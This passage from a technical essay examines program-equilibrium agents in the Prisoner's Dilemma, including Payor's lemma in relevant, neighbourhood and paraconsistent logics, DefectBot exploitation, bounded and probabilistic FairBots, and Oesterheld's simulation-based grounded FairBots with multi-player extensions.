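Relevant logics are the reverse case, since they usually have the contraction that Löb's proof needs but reject weakening. This proof of Payor's lemma therefore breaks at line 1. A small model shows that the lemma itself can fail in the relevant logic R. Sentences have the values −2, −1, 1 or 2 and hold when their value is positive. A→B has the value max(−A, B) if A ≤ B, and min(−A, B) otherwise. All theorems of R hold under these rules. Let □A be −2 if A is −2, and 2 otherwise. This box satisfies necessitation, distribution and axiom 4. If x is −1, then □x is 2, □x→x is −2, and □(□x→x) is −2. So □(□x→x)→x has the value 2 and holds, although x does not. Löb's rule also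 fails in this model, so the example does not settle whether Payor's lemma holds in a relevant arithmetic that satisfies Löb's theorem.

Monotonicity is essential too. Take two worlds, where the neighbourhoods of world 1 are {1, 2} and the empty set, and the only neighbourhood of world 2 is {1, 2}. Let x be false at both:

| World | x | □x | □x→x | □(□x→x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
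| 2 | false | false | true | false |

The agent's definition holds because x and □(□x→x) have the same value at each world, but x does not hold. Line 2 of the proof fails at world 1. This frame has necessitation and satisfies principle C, so C cannot replace monotonicity. The example shows that the definition alone doesn't imply cooperation, though an arithmetical theory might prove cooperation another way.

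In LP, the paraconsistent logic without modus ponens, the proof fails only at its last line. Let w have access to u, and let u have access to nothing:

| World | x | □x | □x→x | □(□x→x) | □(□x→x)→x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | both | true | both | true | both |
| w | false | both | both | both | both |

Lines 1 to 5 hold at both worlds, but x is simply false at w. Changing the agent's condition therefore doesn't help in LP.

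### Exploitation when consistency is provable

The new condition has a serious danger, which is that it can make an agent cooperate with DefectBot. When one of Critch's group agents plays DefectBot, E is equivalent to ⊥, because DefectBot never cooperates. The agent's condition □(□E→E) becomes □(□⊥→⊥), or □¬□⊥, so it cooperates if its theory proves its own consistency. For ordinary provability, □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, which is false, so the agent defects. But if □ is a Rosser predicate, PA proves ¬□⊥, so the agent cooperates and gets 0, while DefectBot gets 3. The same happens in Ahrenbach's logics, which refute B(⊥).

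A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* raises the worry that if an agent could prove that E (the statement that everyone cooperates) has no proof, □E→E would follow trivially and the agent would cooperate for no good reason. The commenter later added that, by Löb's theorem, no consistent theory can prove this about its own proofs. The group agents can therefore cooperate with each other without Löb's theorem, but they need it to rule out such unjustified cooperation. With the theorem, a proof of □E→E yields a proof of E, so if the theory is sound, everyone cooperates.

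In S, where Löb's rule fails, consistency isn't provable and DefectBot cannot exploit the group agent, but the following opponent can. Let h be the sentence that two copies of FairBot cooperate, and let the opponent cooperate with everyone if h is provable and otherwise defect. S doesn't prove h, so this opponent always defects. Let A be the group agent's move and E be A∧h, with weak conjunction. Then □E implies □h and hence h. □E also implies □(□E→E), by weakening and monotonicity, and hence A. So □E→E is a theorem, and the agent cooperates while the opponent defects.

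The Payorian FairBot does not have this weakness. Suppose it cooperates, so that A is true:

1. By its definition, the theory proves □A→B.
2. By necessitation, the theory also proves □(□A→B), and therefore A.
3. By necessitation again, it proves □A, and with step 1 it proves B.

The Payorian FairBot therefore cooperates only if its theory proves that the opponent cooperates, and it cannot be exploited if the theory is sound. A comment on Critch's post proves A→□B inside PA, using axiom 4. The argument above is made from outside the theory and requires only necessitation and modus ponens, so it also covers Rosser predicates and S. The agent is protected because the hypothesis in its test, □A, becomes true when it cooperates, whereas the group agent's hypothesis, □E, can stay false.

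This safer condition doesn't extend easily to larger groups. Suppose each of three agents, A, B and C, cooperates if it can prove that the other two cooperate whenever its own cooperation is provable. On a loop of three worlds, each with access only to the next, let B defect only at the first world, C only at the second and A only at the third. All three definitions hold at every world, so distribution and necessitation are not enough to prove that everyone cooperates. Adding axiom 4 would be enough, but a provability predicate with distribution and axiom 4 already satisfies Löb's theorem.

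### Short proofs and probabilities

Another comment on Critch's post adapts the Payorian FairBot to bounded searches. The agent looks for a proof, of some length i up to its limit k, that "if my cooperation has a proof of length i+C, my opponent cooperates". The constant C is meant to cover the extra length needed to prove that the agent cooperates once it has found a proof of this conditional. If verifying a proof of length i takes up to e(i) symbols, as in the previous section, the bound must be some g(i) slightly above e(i) instead of i+C.

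With this change, the agent is unexploitable. If it finds a proof of length i, its cooperation has a proof of length at most g(i). The hypothesis of the conditional is then true, so by soundness the opponent cooperates.

Two such agents also cooperate if their limits are large and of similar size. Adding a few symbols to a proof of length g(i) that the first agent cooperates gives a proof of the conditional the second agent is looking for. S has a short general proof of this, so both agents find the proofs they need. Unlike the argument for DupocBot, this one doesn't require S to prove the bounded form of axiom 4.

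A bounded version of the group agent would be riskier, because S can prove its own consistency up to any given proof length. If such a proof fits within the agent's limit, DefectBot can exploit the agent.

Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, hopes that Payor's lemma will also help uncertain agents. Löb's theorem is a poor model for them because it implies that an agent can trust its belief in x only if it already believes x, but someone can be almost certain that their probability for x is accurate and still think x unlikely. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) proposes a probabilistic version of the lemma, although in a note its author stands by only some of the post's core intuitions.

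In a simple probabilistic version, □A means that the agent gives A a probability of at least 0.9. Distribution fails, because A and A→B can each have probability 0.9 while B has only 0.8. Monotonicity holds if the agent's probabilities are coherent, since B is then at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. So by the proof above, Payor's lemma applies if the theory can prove that the probabilities are coherent and that each of its theorems gets a probability of at least 0.9.

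But such a theory also proves ¬□⊥, and any group agent that gives this theorem a probability of at least 0.9 cooperates with DefectBot. The Payorian FairBot also loses its guarantee, because a sentence with probability 0.9 need not be provable.

### Running the opponent instead

The second approach uses no proofs. If two agents each run the other's program and copy the result, they run each other forever. Their equations, a ↔ b and b ↔ a, have two solutions, but the programs never reach either. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, adds a small chance of stopping. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating in a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move.

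Suppose two copies play with ε = 0.1. Each run has a 10% chance of stopping the chain, so the chain has 10 runs on average, and only about 0.5% of chains exceed 50. The last run always cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both agents cooperate. If a and b are now the probabilities that they cooperate, then

a = ε + (1−ε)b and b = ε + (1−ε)a.

For any ε above 0, the only solution is a = b = 1. The grounding also gives a solution to the match that previously had none, where one agent copies and the other does the opposite. There b = 1−a, so a = 1/(2−ε), or about 0.53 when ε is 0.1. None of this depends on the laws of a provability predicate, because the random stopping replaces the fixed-point theorem in ensuring a unique solution.

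The price is that the agent sometimes cooperates with DefectBot:

| ε | Average runs in a chain of two copies | Grounded FairBot's payoff v. DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the runs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and DefectBot gets 1+2ε, so a player gains by switching to DefectBot only if ε is above ½. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld 2022) allows values up to ⅔ because its payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator.

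Simulation also works on opponents that are hard to reason about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but one can still run it. However, the opponent has to halt, and a grounded FairBot that runs a proof-searching opponent also has to carry out that opponent's search.

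### Do the different kinds of agent cooperate?

Oesterheld shows that grounded FairBots cooperate with the main proof-based agents. Let G be the statement that the grounded FairBot cooperates and A the statement that its opponent does. The grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so A→G is provable. How much more we need to prove cooperation depends on the opponent.

Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC (short for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent") searches for a proof of A→G. It finds one and cooperates, so the grounded FairBot cooperates too. This requires only necessitation and modus ponens.

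An ordinary FairBot cooperates if G is provable, so □G→A. With A→G this yields □G→G, and Löb's theorem then gives G. If Löb's theorem isn't available, a Payorian FairBot can take FairBot's place:

1. A implies G, which by weakening implies □A→G.
2. By monotonicity, □A implies □(□A→G), which by definition implies A, and hence G.
3. So □A→G is a theorem, and by necessitation so is □(□A→G). Both agents therefore cooperate.

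PrudentBot needs an adjustment to cooperate with the grounded FairBot, because it requires its opponent to provably defect against DefectBot, and the grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1−ε. Oesterheld's version relaxes this requirement, so that the probability must provably be at least θ. If θ is at most 1−ε, both agents cooperate. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 1, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.2 on the payoff scale used here, while the grounded FairBot gets 0.9. With θ lowered to 0.9, both get 2.

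If ε is at most ⅔ and θ at most 1−ε, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium in Oesterheld's game. CliqueBot defects against all four, and they don't cooperate with it either. (The grounded FairBot still has its chance ε of cooperating.)

### Simulation with three or more players

With three players, each grounded FairBot would have to run both of the others. If ε is 0.1, a run ends at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts two more. The probability q that all the runs eventually stop is the smallest solution of q = 0.1 + 0.9q², which is only 1/9.

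Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving each program a sequence of random numbers. The program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count, T, is the maximum depth of its nested simulations. When it simulates the others, it removes some numbers from the start of the sequence it passes on, so that they have a smaller count. If T is 0, the program acts without simulating anyone. The programs stop with probability 1, although their average running time is infinite for ε below ½. If they store the results of earlier simulations instead of repeating them, the average becomes finite and grows polynomially with 1/ε.

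If all players also share the same random sequence, these programs can achieve in equilibrium any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit that player to.

Without shared randomness, some of these equilibria disappear. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, three pirates can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces. If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire the lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

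Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability ¾. The other two programs each detect this with probability at most ¾. Because they can't coordinate their detection, they sometimes fail to punish together. The first pirate still gets 10 21/32 on average if both punish by defecting, and 10¾ if both hire the lawyer. Mixing the punishments doesn't help. The first pirate therefore gets more by cheating than the 10 it would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs of a very general kind cannot achieve every equilibrium that CliqueBot-style programs can.
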